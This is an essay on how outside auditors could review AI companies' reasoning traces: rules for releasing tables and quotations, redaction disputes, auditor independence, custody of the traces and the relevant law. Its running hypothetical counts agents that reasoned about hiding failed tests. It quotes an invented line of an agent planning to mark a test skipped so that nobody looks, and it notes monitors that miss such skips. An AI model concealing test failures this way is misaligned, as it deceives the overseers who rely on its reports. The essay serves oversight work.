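Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Setting up output checking processes* that services with fixed rules make informal exceptions anyway. These services then need trained staff as well as the junior staff who can apply the rules, so fixed rules save less money than they seem to. The services may also treat researchers unequally because nobody has written down the grounds for an exception.

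In an audit, case-by-case judgement can also let a checker who works for the company find reasons to hold back an embarrassing figure. Fixed rules leave less room for that, but some would suit an audit badly. For example, UK LLC's ban on zeros would stop the auditor from reporting that one model's traces contained no cases. The company and the auditor should therefore agree on the rules for tables, with a written list of exceptions, before the visit. They should also adopt Green and colleagues' advice that checkers look only for confidentiality risks and leave the quality of the research to the researcher.

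### Workloads, mistakes and software

OpenSAFELY, the system for analysing English doctors' records, assigns two checkers to each request. They grade every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take less than 30 minutes and most requests take less than seven days. In 2023 the core team had a dozen trained checkers, all of whom also used the platform for research, according to the institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023). An audit that produces one report would need far less labour, though its checkers would have to read more text.

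Green and colleagues report good evidence that researchers make errors when they check their own outputs, but found little agreement on how to measure the performance of professional checkers. Practitioners have suggested measuring how often one of two checkers misses a problem that the other catches.

That measure can also give a rough estimate of how many problems both checkers missed. Suppose one checker finds 12 problems and another, working separately, finds 10, of which 8 are the same. The first checker caught 80% of the problems the second one found, so those 12 are probably about 80% of the total, which would be 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same things. The method also requires both checkers to review everything, whereas Green and colleagues recommend a sequence that takes less work, in which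 the second checker sees only what the first has passed.

Software can do some of the checking. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a free tool called SACRO. The researcher replaces the usual command for making a table with SACRO's version, which also tests the table against limits that the data holder has set. SACRO can blank out a cell with a low count and recalculate the totals so that nobody can work out the missing number. If the researcher wants to keep the cell, SACRO passes the request and the reason to a human checker.

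In Smith, Albashir and colleagues' *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, staff at a Scottish health enclave report that the tool was as accurate as a human checker on old projects. This was a test at one site, and they give no error rates. *Quantitative Data* says all the UK's secure facilities for social science plan to adopt SACRO. An auditor could use it to check tables but not text, which researchers can only attach as a file for a person to read.

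### Repairing a table from the audit

In the hypothetical audit, suppose an AI reader searched all 2,000,000 transcripts, a second AI reader removed most of the false alarms, and the auditor read the 226 flagged traces that remained. The auditor confirmed that 126 of them contained reasoning about hiding a failed test, and drafted this table:

| Team | Model A | Model B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
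| Billing | 31 | 17 | 48 |
| Search | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| Deployment | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| All teams | 93 | 33 | 126 |

If the minimum count for release is 10, auditors cannot take a count of 3 out of the secure environment. If only one engineer in the deployment team uses Model B, releasing that count would let colleagues work out whose agents had misbehaved, and they might blame the engineer.

Replacing the 3 with a dash would not hide it, because a reader could subtract 38 from 41. The auditor would have to blank out at least three more cells to prevent this, which would leave only the billing figures and the totals. Merging two teams loses less:

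| Team | Model A | Model B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 31 | 17 | 48 |
| Search and deployment | 62 | 16 | 78 |
| All teams | 93 | 33 | 126 |

The auditor also wants to publish a version of the table that covers only work on products already on sale. It is identical except that the search and deployment teams have 15 cases for Model B instead of 16, which reduces the totals by one. Every number in both tables is above 10, but subtracting one table from the other shows that a single case came from an agent working on a product not yet on sale. If only one engineer in those teams is working on such a product, colleagues can again identify the run.

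Rounding to the nearest 5 would not fully solve this. Both 16 and 15 would become 15, but the two teams' totals of 78 and 77 would become 80 and 75, so a reader could still tell that the second table left something out. The auditor should publish only the table that covers all the work. Readers would lose the comparison, but the auditor could still tell them that excluding unlaunched products barely changes the result.

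Another possible repair is noise, meaning small random changes to the figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that a June 2026 order bans noise in the Bureau's new statistics, after concerns that it made them less accurate and less trustworthy. Under the order, the Bureau should preferably use broader categories or rounding, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. Outside researchers at the data centres may still use other methods. An auditor would do better to avoid noise, because readers may already suspect that the company has influenced the numbers.

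The minimum should apply to the people behind the traces as well as to the traces, because all 16 cases in the merged cell could come from one engineer's agents. The Census Bureau likewise asks researchers to count separate people, households or firms. A dominance rule would help if 15 of the 16 cases came from a single project. The Bureau's minimum of three businesses cannot apply, since every figure in the audit is about the same company. The rules can protect that company's engineers, customers and unlaunched products, but they can't make the company anonymous.

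Readers also need to know how many transcripts each group produced, because 62 cases might reflect heavy use of Model A rather than worse behaviour. If the company considers the exact numbers commercially sensitive, the auditor can publish rounded rates per 100,000 transcripts. Readers could still estimate the number of transcripts from the rate and the case count, but only roughly.

Repeated audits make differencing easier, since anyone can subtract last quarter's running total from this quarter's. *Quantitative Data* describes older programs, such as tauArgus, that search several tables for numbers a reader could recover. These programs take a long time to set up for each new table, so they suit few research projects, but they could be worthwhile for an auditor who publishes the same table every quarter.

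### Why quotations are harder

A minimum count cannot make a quotation safe. If 500 traces contain the same password, quoting any one of them gives it away.

When Census Bureau staff looked for rules on quoting interviews, they found plenty of advice to protect people's identities but very little on how to do it. Pascale and colleagues wrote their own guidelines, which the Bureau approved in 2019. Under these guidelines, researchers remove names, small places and exact dates from quotations, along with anything else a reader could match to a news report or public database, such as details of an accident. They may publish the rest if it doesn't identify anyone.

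For interviews with members of the public, the guidelines measure risk by how many people in the area fit a description, rather than how many took part in the study. In a city of 100,000, describing a speaker as a woman reveals very little, but describing her as a Native Hawaiian woman might identify her. Similarly, a trace about leap-year invoices for an energy supplier could point to one customer even without a name. *Qualitative Data*, an online guide, says software can remove names and places but cannot yet deal with clues like these.

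Health researchers have not settled on one method either. Green, Ritchie and colleagues, in *What are the output disclosure control issues associated with qualitative data?*, explain that patients may be identifiable in published psychiatric case studies, which rely on their informed consent. For interviews, removing identifying details may be enough. Withholding free text, as UK Biobank does with clinical notes, avoids the problem but would leave an auditor with nothing to quote. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, an expert can approve a release if the risk of identifying someone is "very small", but has to decide how small that is.

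The company's consent would help only a little in an audit, because the company can agree to publish its own methods but cannot consent for a customer whose details an agent copied into a trace.

### What each rule costs the reader

The company and the auditor could agree on several rules for quotations. Their effects are easiest to see on an invented passage:

| Version | Text in the report |
|---|---|
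| Original | "Test 17 still fails for Acme Energy's leap-year invoices. If I mark it as skipped, the run comes out green and nobody will look." |
| Details removed | "[Test] still fails for [customer]'s invoices. If I mark it as skipped, the run comes out green and nobody will look." |
| Paraphrase | The agent considered skipping a test that it could not get to pass. |

Readers lose almost nothing when the checker removes names here, because the words that show an intention to conceal are still there. They can lose more if the checker also removes methods. For example, if the agent had described a new way to fake a test result and the checker cut the description, readers would have to trust the auditor that the result really was fake.

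The paraphrase protects the customer and the exact wording, but it leaves out the evidence of concealment. A reader might reasonably conclude that the agent planned to report the skipped test. *Stewarding qualitative data* (Green, 2026) shows a similar loss in a fictional interview. A prisoner recalls a named governor saying that the prisoner would never get parole. In a cautious rewrite, an unnamed member of staff says the prisoner is not eligible for early release, which makes a personal threat sound like routine administration.

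Green suggests keeping the governor's role, giving an approximate date, and adding a note to explain the changes. Researchers could keep a fuller version under restricted access. An auditor who has to paraphrase should likewise keep the detail that supports the finding, for example that the agent planned to skip a failing test and expected nobody to look. Paraphrasing does not make dangerous information safe, because a clear description of a security flaw can help an attacker as much as the original.

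A cap on quotations, like the limit of thirty passages in the Hugging Face report, restricts what a rival could learn, although a few short passages reveal little anyway. How much the cap hurts readers depends on how the auditor chooses which passages to quote. If the auditor picks the ten most striking, readers cannot tell whether they are typical. The auditor could instead choose five of the ten at random from the 126 confirmed cases and label them as random.

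A strict limit on the length of quotations can also mislead readers. The agent that wrote "I'll hide the failed tests by default so the page isn't cluttered" was following its instructions. If the quotation stopped after "tests", it would look like a confession. The limit should leave room for the surrounding sentences.

Someone with security expertise needs to review the passages for dangerous detail, because a checker who knows statistics may not recognise a way to attack a computer. Green and colleagues advise data services to bring in specialists for skills they rarely need. If a passage describes an unfixed flaw, the checker can withhold the passage until the company fixes the flaw. Readers would not lose that evidence permanently if the report set a date for reviewing the passage again.

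A second checker catches some of the first one's mistakes but can also lead to too many harmless passages being blocked. If each checker wrongly blocks 5% of harmless passages, and either can block a passage alone, together they could block almost 10%. When the checkers disagree, they should discuss the passage with the auditor and try cutting part of it before removing all of it.

Finally, the enclave should log everything it releases. SATRE, a specification for secure research environments, calls for a record of what left, when and on whose authority. Checkers need this record to compare new tables with old ones and to add up the quotations across several reports. Readers could at least learn from a short public version how much evidence was withheld and why. For example, it might list twelve withheld passages, eight because of customer details and four because of an unfixed flaw.

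### Confirmation by a second auditor

Even with sensible rules, readers would see only a few of the 126 cases. The auditor could have the rest checked without releasing them by asking a second auditor from another organisation to read the evidence in the same room.

The Census Bureau's interview studies offer a partial model. A 2016 government directive requires agencies to document their analysis of test interviews so that an outsider can trace the findings back to the original data. Pascale and colleagues let researchers move details that are too revealing to publish into a confidential appendix. The first auditor could leave a similar appendix in the room, listing the transcripts that support each claim in the report.

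The second auditor would read a random 60 of the 126 confirmed cases, mixed with 30 of the 100 flagged traces that the first auditor had rejected, without being told which were which. At two hours per transcript, this would take one person about four and a half weeks. If the second auditor agreed with all 60 confirmed cases, readers could be 95% confident that the two would disagree on no more than 4 of the 126. The 30 rejected traces would show whether the first auditor had been too strict.

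The second auditor should also compare each paraphrase with the original and read the twelve withheld passages. The report could then state that an independent reader found the paraphrases accurate and agreed that the withheld passages supported the finding. That statement would be better evidence than the first auditor's word alone and would reveal almost nothing more about the traces.

Readers would still have to trust two people instead of checking for themselves. The second auditor would work from the same archive, so they would be no better able to notice missing transcripts. The two auditors might also know each other well or share assumptions about what counts as concealment. The company would have to let one more outsider read its traces, which would slightly increase the risk of a leak.

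Using a second auditor is reasonable when an important finding rests on passages that readers cannot see, but it may not be worth another month's work when the published table and quotations already support the finding. If the two auditors disagree about whether moving Test 17 to a legacy folder was concealment, the report should give both counts so readers can see how much the result depends on judgement.

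## Who admits auditors, redacts reports and settles disputes

An AI company that opens its reasoning traces to auditors can choose who gets access, what they see and what they take away. It is also the subject of the audit, and could lose customers or face lawsuits if the result is bad. A statistical office has the same powers over the researchers it hosts, but it is rarely the subject of their research. If economists at a Census Bureau data centre find that imports have pushed down wages in some towns, the Bureau has no reason to object.

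### How confidentiality rules can suppress a finding

A company has good reasons to vet auditors, since one might be about to join a rival. But it could also use vetting to turn away an auditor known for harsh reports. It could refuse a request for transcripts to protect customers' details, or because it knows the transcripts would make it look bad. During output checking, an employee could remove a customer's name from the report, and also a sentence revealing that managers knew tests had been skipped. The company could cite confidentiality every time, and readers would have no way to check whether that was the real reason.

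Companies could also mislead the public by blocking whole reports. Suppose auditors complete ten audits, seven with favourable results and three with unfavourable ones, and the companies block two of the unfavourable reports. Readers would see eight reports, seven of them (88%) favourable, although only 70% of the audits had favourable results. If auditors announced every audit at the start, readers would at least know that two reports were missing.

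### What OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI had reviewed it and approved it in writing. The contracts treated as confidential the tester's work, the contract terms, and the outputs of any model still unreleased on the planned publication date. A tester who found an unreleased model scheming would have needed OpenAI's permission to report it or to disclose the clause that restricted reporting.

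OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved publications by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. One of the excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. That exception could be very wide, because a company could argue that every raw trace is a trade secret.

### The terms of November 2026

OpenAI's newer agreements still give the company some influence over the text of reports, but auditors can now tell readers about the restrictions. The table compares the 2025 contracts with the terms Transluce announced, Apollo Research's terms as Mowshowitz quotes them, and the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

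| Arrangement | The company's power over the report | What the auditor may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Must approve it in writing | Contract terms are confidential |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Sees it in advance and may request redaction of non-public information | What Transluce asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | May request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused confirmations limit the conclusions |
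| METR at Anthropic | May redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

Apollo's terms offer the clearest protection for an unfavourable finding, but OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind it. Apollo could then report that agents had tried to subvert their monitors but show readers nothing to support it, and OpenAI could publicly disagree.

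OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These grounds are sensible, and they don't include having written a critical report in the past. But a company that wants a gentle audit can get one without rejecting anyone, by inviting a friendlier organisation.

The rule on company confirmations affects anything Apollo learns by talking to OpenAI staff. If an engineer said that colleagues noticed agents skipping tests months ago, Apollo could publish this only if it established the fact independently, perhaps from an old incident record, or if OpenAI confirmed it. The rule protects OpenAI from one person's faulty memory, but OpenAI could refuse to confirm something true and damaging. Apollo may tell readers about the refusal, which would be more informative if OpenAI routinely confirmed harmless statements.

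The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify, since a company might keep a model in-house because it behaves badly. Under the 2025 contracts, this ground for keeping a model's outputs confidential ended once OpenAI released the model. Transluce's restriction also concerns models that the public cannot use.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so managers cannot hide a serious problem from it. The committee is part of OpenAI's governance, though Transluce calls it independent. Transluce's announcement mentions no outside arbitrator.

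Apollo has already used its freedom to complain publicly. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said OpenAI saw the work as limited to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had also said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Under the 2025 contracts, it would probably have needed OpenAI's permission to discuss the terms. The complaint doesn't give Apollo the missing records, but readers will know not to treat a clean report as a general verdict on OpenAI's models.

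### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact when METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

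METR was able to publish its main conclusion, which was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It could also explain how uncertain this was:

- METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.
- Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
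- Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other developers' models brought the estimate down to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential material that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because evidence of how one company speeds up its research might help another do the same. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material fits that description.

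METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, so the redactions were a greater loss to readers than if the evidence had been clear-cut.

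METR still used its access to correct the public record. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

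METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted the details of its private report and chose not to.

A company would have a much weaker case for similar redactions in an audit of reasoning traces. In the hypothetical audit, the auditor confirmed 126 cases among 2,000,000 transcripts. A rival couldn't learn how to train a model from that number, or from most sentences in which an agent decides to skip a test.

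### Influence without redaction

Auditors may soften a report before anyone asks them to. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this had affected the design of the exercise. For example, it gave companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers could not have learned about these choices from the redactions alone.

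Auditors that take no fees from a company have less to lose from a harsh report, but they still need the company to grant them access again. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered payment to all its outside testers, that some declined it, and that payment never depended on the results.

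Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult when the company supplies the models, the records and most of the computing. Independent funding would help, as would an agreement covering several audits, which would make it harder for the company to drop an auditor after one bad report.

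Close relationships have not stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed an Anthropic report that rated the risk from automated research as very low, and concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support this (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It published one review of the report as first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and explained the differences so that readers could see what had changed after METR and Anthropic talked.

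The company had more influence over METR's summary for the launch of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) had access to the model with visible reasoning for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers have only the final version. An auditor whose text a company can edit should also publish the first draft, or at least list the substantive changes.

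### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who read traces also need employees to explain them, and a dispute at OpenAI has probably made employees more cautious. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. They were Tomek Korbak, METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the incident; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

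OpenAI said it had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no specific reasons. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR.

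The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their joint letter, they said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

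Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right without the evidence behind OpenAI's decision. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. OpenAI has not ended that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR the following month. The fear of narrower access looks more reasonable, given what Apollo and Transluce have said about their access.

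A written agreement made before the audit could prevent many such disputes. It would list the employees who may talk to the auditor, the subjects they may discuss and the documents they may hand over. The company would also promise not to punish anyone who follows it. The company and the auditor could both keep a log of what they exchange. But if staff may speak only about approved subjects, an engineer who knows about a hidden problem may keep quiet. The agreement should also give employees a confidential way to reach the auditor or the board committee without asking their managers.

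### Standards for redaction and disputes

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose a narrow right to redact. The company would see the report first and could remove sensitive information that fits an agreed definition. The auditor would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The auditor would also tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. If the company refused a request for access, it would have to give the auditor its reasons.

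In the hypothetical audit, the agreement could limit redactions to personal details, unfixed security flaws, unreleased products and methods that a rival could copy. Suppose the company asks the auditor to remove a customer's name, the figure of 126 cases, and a sentence saying that engineers had known about the problem since spring. The auditor would remove the name because it is a personal detail. The figure would stay because it fits none of the agreed categories, even if the company called it commercially sensitive on the grounds that it could put off customers. The sentence about the engineers would also stay, once the auditor had confirmed it from the company's records.

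The agreement also needs deadlines. Constantin reported that OpenAI's principles give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish. Without a deadline, a company could delay a report for as long as it left the problem unfixed. An auditor could still keep to a quarterly schedule by publishing the finding on time and withholding only the description of an unfixed flaw.

Someone outside both organisations should settle disputes over redaction. METR (2025) set a partial precedent when it compared the full text of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models with the public version. METR found that the redactions were "justified on balance" and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. A third organisation could do the same for an auditor's report, reading only the disputed passages and deciding whether they fit the agreed categories. The company would have to show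 another outsider some confidential text, but only a few paragraphs.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around the company's own safety claims, which the auditor would try to verify or disprove. OpenAI defines such a claim as a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. The company can't easily dismiss a bad result because it has committed in advance to what it believes. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if auditors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

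Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims are too vague to verify and that no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants investigators to form their own hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers could then judge the auditors too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and notes that her team's report on Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

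An audit can combine the two approaches, but it should look beyond the company's claims. A company might truthfully claim that its monitors catch any agent that deletes a test, while its agents hide failures by marking tests as skipped. An auditor who checked only the claim would confirm it and miss the skipped tests.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, should make audits easier to compare. If other auditors follow Transluce in using it to document the conditions they work under, readers could see whether one company redacts more or admits auditors to fewer systems than another. But a reporting standard does not oblige a company to improve those conditions. Charnock and colleagues would put more pressure on the company by making a senior employee formally responsible for its response and having it publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious problems would go to the board or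 a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if nobody dealt with them.

### Who should hold the traces

A company could give the traces to another organisation to hold. The main candidates are a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and a neutral host with no stake in the result, which would run a data enclave for several companies.

| Custodian | Independence | Security | Cost |
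|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Low, because it controls the records and has an interest in the result | No extra copy, but little protection against tampering by the company | Lowest, because it already has the records and computers |
| Government institute | No commercial interest, but exposed to political pressure | Could use security-cleared staff and buildings, but creates another copy | Taxpayers pay, and budgets can change every year |
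| Neutral host | High if companies cannot withdraw its funding | Creates another copy, and a tempting target if it serves several companies | High to set up, but lower per audit if companies share it |

Storage would cost very little, because the hypothetical archive's 80 billion tokens come to about 320 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Its small size also makes the archive easy to steal. Having an AI model read all of it would cost $80,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. A host would probably spend more than that on guards, vetted staff and output checkers, who must be there even when no audit is under way.

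The company's own systems may be no safer. EconoTimes also cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. But moving the traces would give hackers a second target, and they could still attack the company's systems.

Attackers also target small nonprofits. Someone stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). It already restricts what its own staff know through six levels of confidentiality, and it shares the most sensitive information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models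 by codename (METR, 2026). These measures suit an organisation that handles limited amounts of secret material, but one holding complete archives from several AI companies would need much stronger measures.

A government institute could probably afford better protection, and a company could not end its funding. But the government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may be one of their customers. A hiring freeze can also quickly stop access to records, as the closures at American statistical agencies in 2025 showed. NORC, which hosts confidential investment data for other organisations, shows that a neutral host can work commercially. Its clients provide data voluntarily, though, and an AI company that disliked an audit could stop providing traces.

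For a first audit, the company should keep the traces and give up some control over everything else. An outside organisation could hold the list of transcript hashes, so that the company could not swap records undetected. It could also keep a sealed copy of the auditor's full report for use in a dispute. It would not hold the archive of traces, so a thief who broke in would gain much less. A neutral host for the traces would make more sense once several companies had regular audits and could share the cost, or if an auditor found that a company had tampered with its records.

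### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements rest on contracts and promises. Anthropic, for example, says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Two recent legal texts go further. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that section of the law.

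Neither provision, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, mentions reasoning traces or limits what a company may redact. The European requirement covers tests of models, so evaluators might satisfy it without seeing any transcripts of a company's agents at work. The Illinois audit covers compliance, so an auditor might need raw traces to check whether a company kept a promise to monitor its agents' reasoning, but not if the company never made one. The company also hires its own auditor, so it can choose one it expects to be lenient.

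Other industries have stronger rules. Charnock and colleagues list American laws and regulations that provide for on-site inspections of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. Government examiners inspect national banks, and a bank can neither choose its examiners nor bar them over an unfavorable report.

Census researchers have no such right of entry, and the Bureau can reject their proposals. But once the Bureau accepts a proposal, the law limits what it may share and for what purpose, and researchers who disclose confidential records can go to prison. The agencies that share the application portal also have official time limits for their reviews. An auditor who leaked reasoning traces would more likely be sued for breach of contract, and a company that broke a public pledge to admit auditors might face only criticism. To give auditors of AI companies a position closer to a bank examiner's,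 lawmakers would have to explicitly allow them to read raw traces when the audit question requires it, and let someone other than the company choose the auditor.
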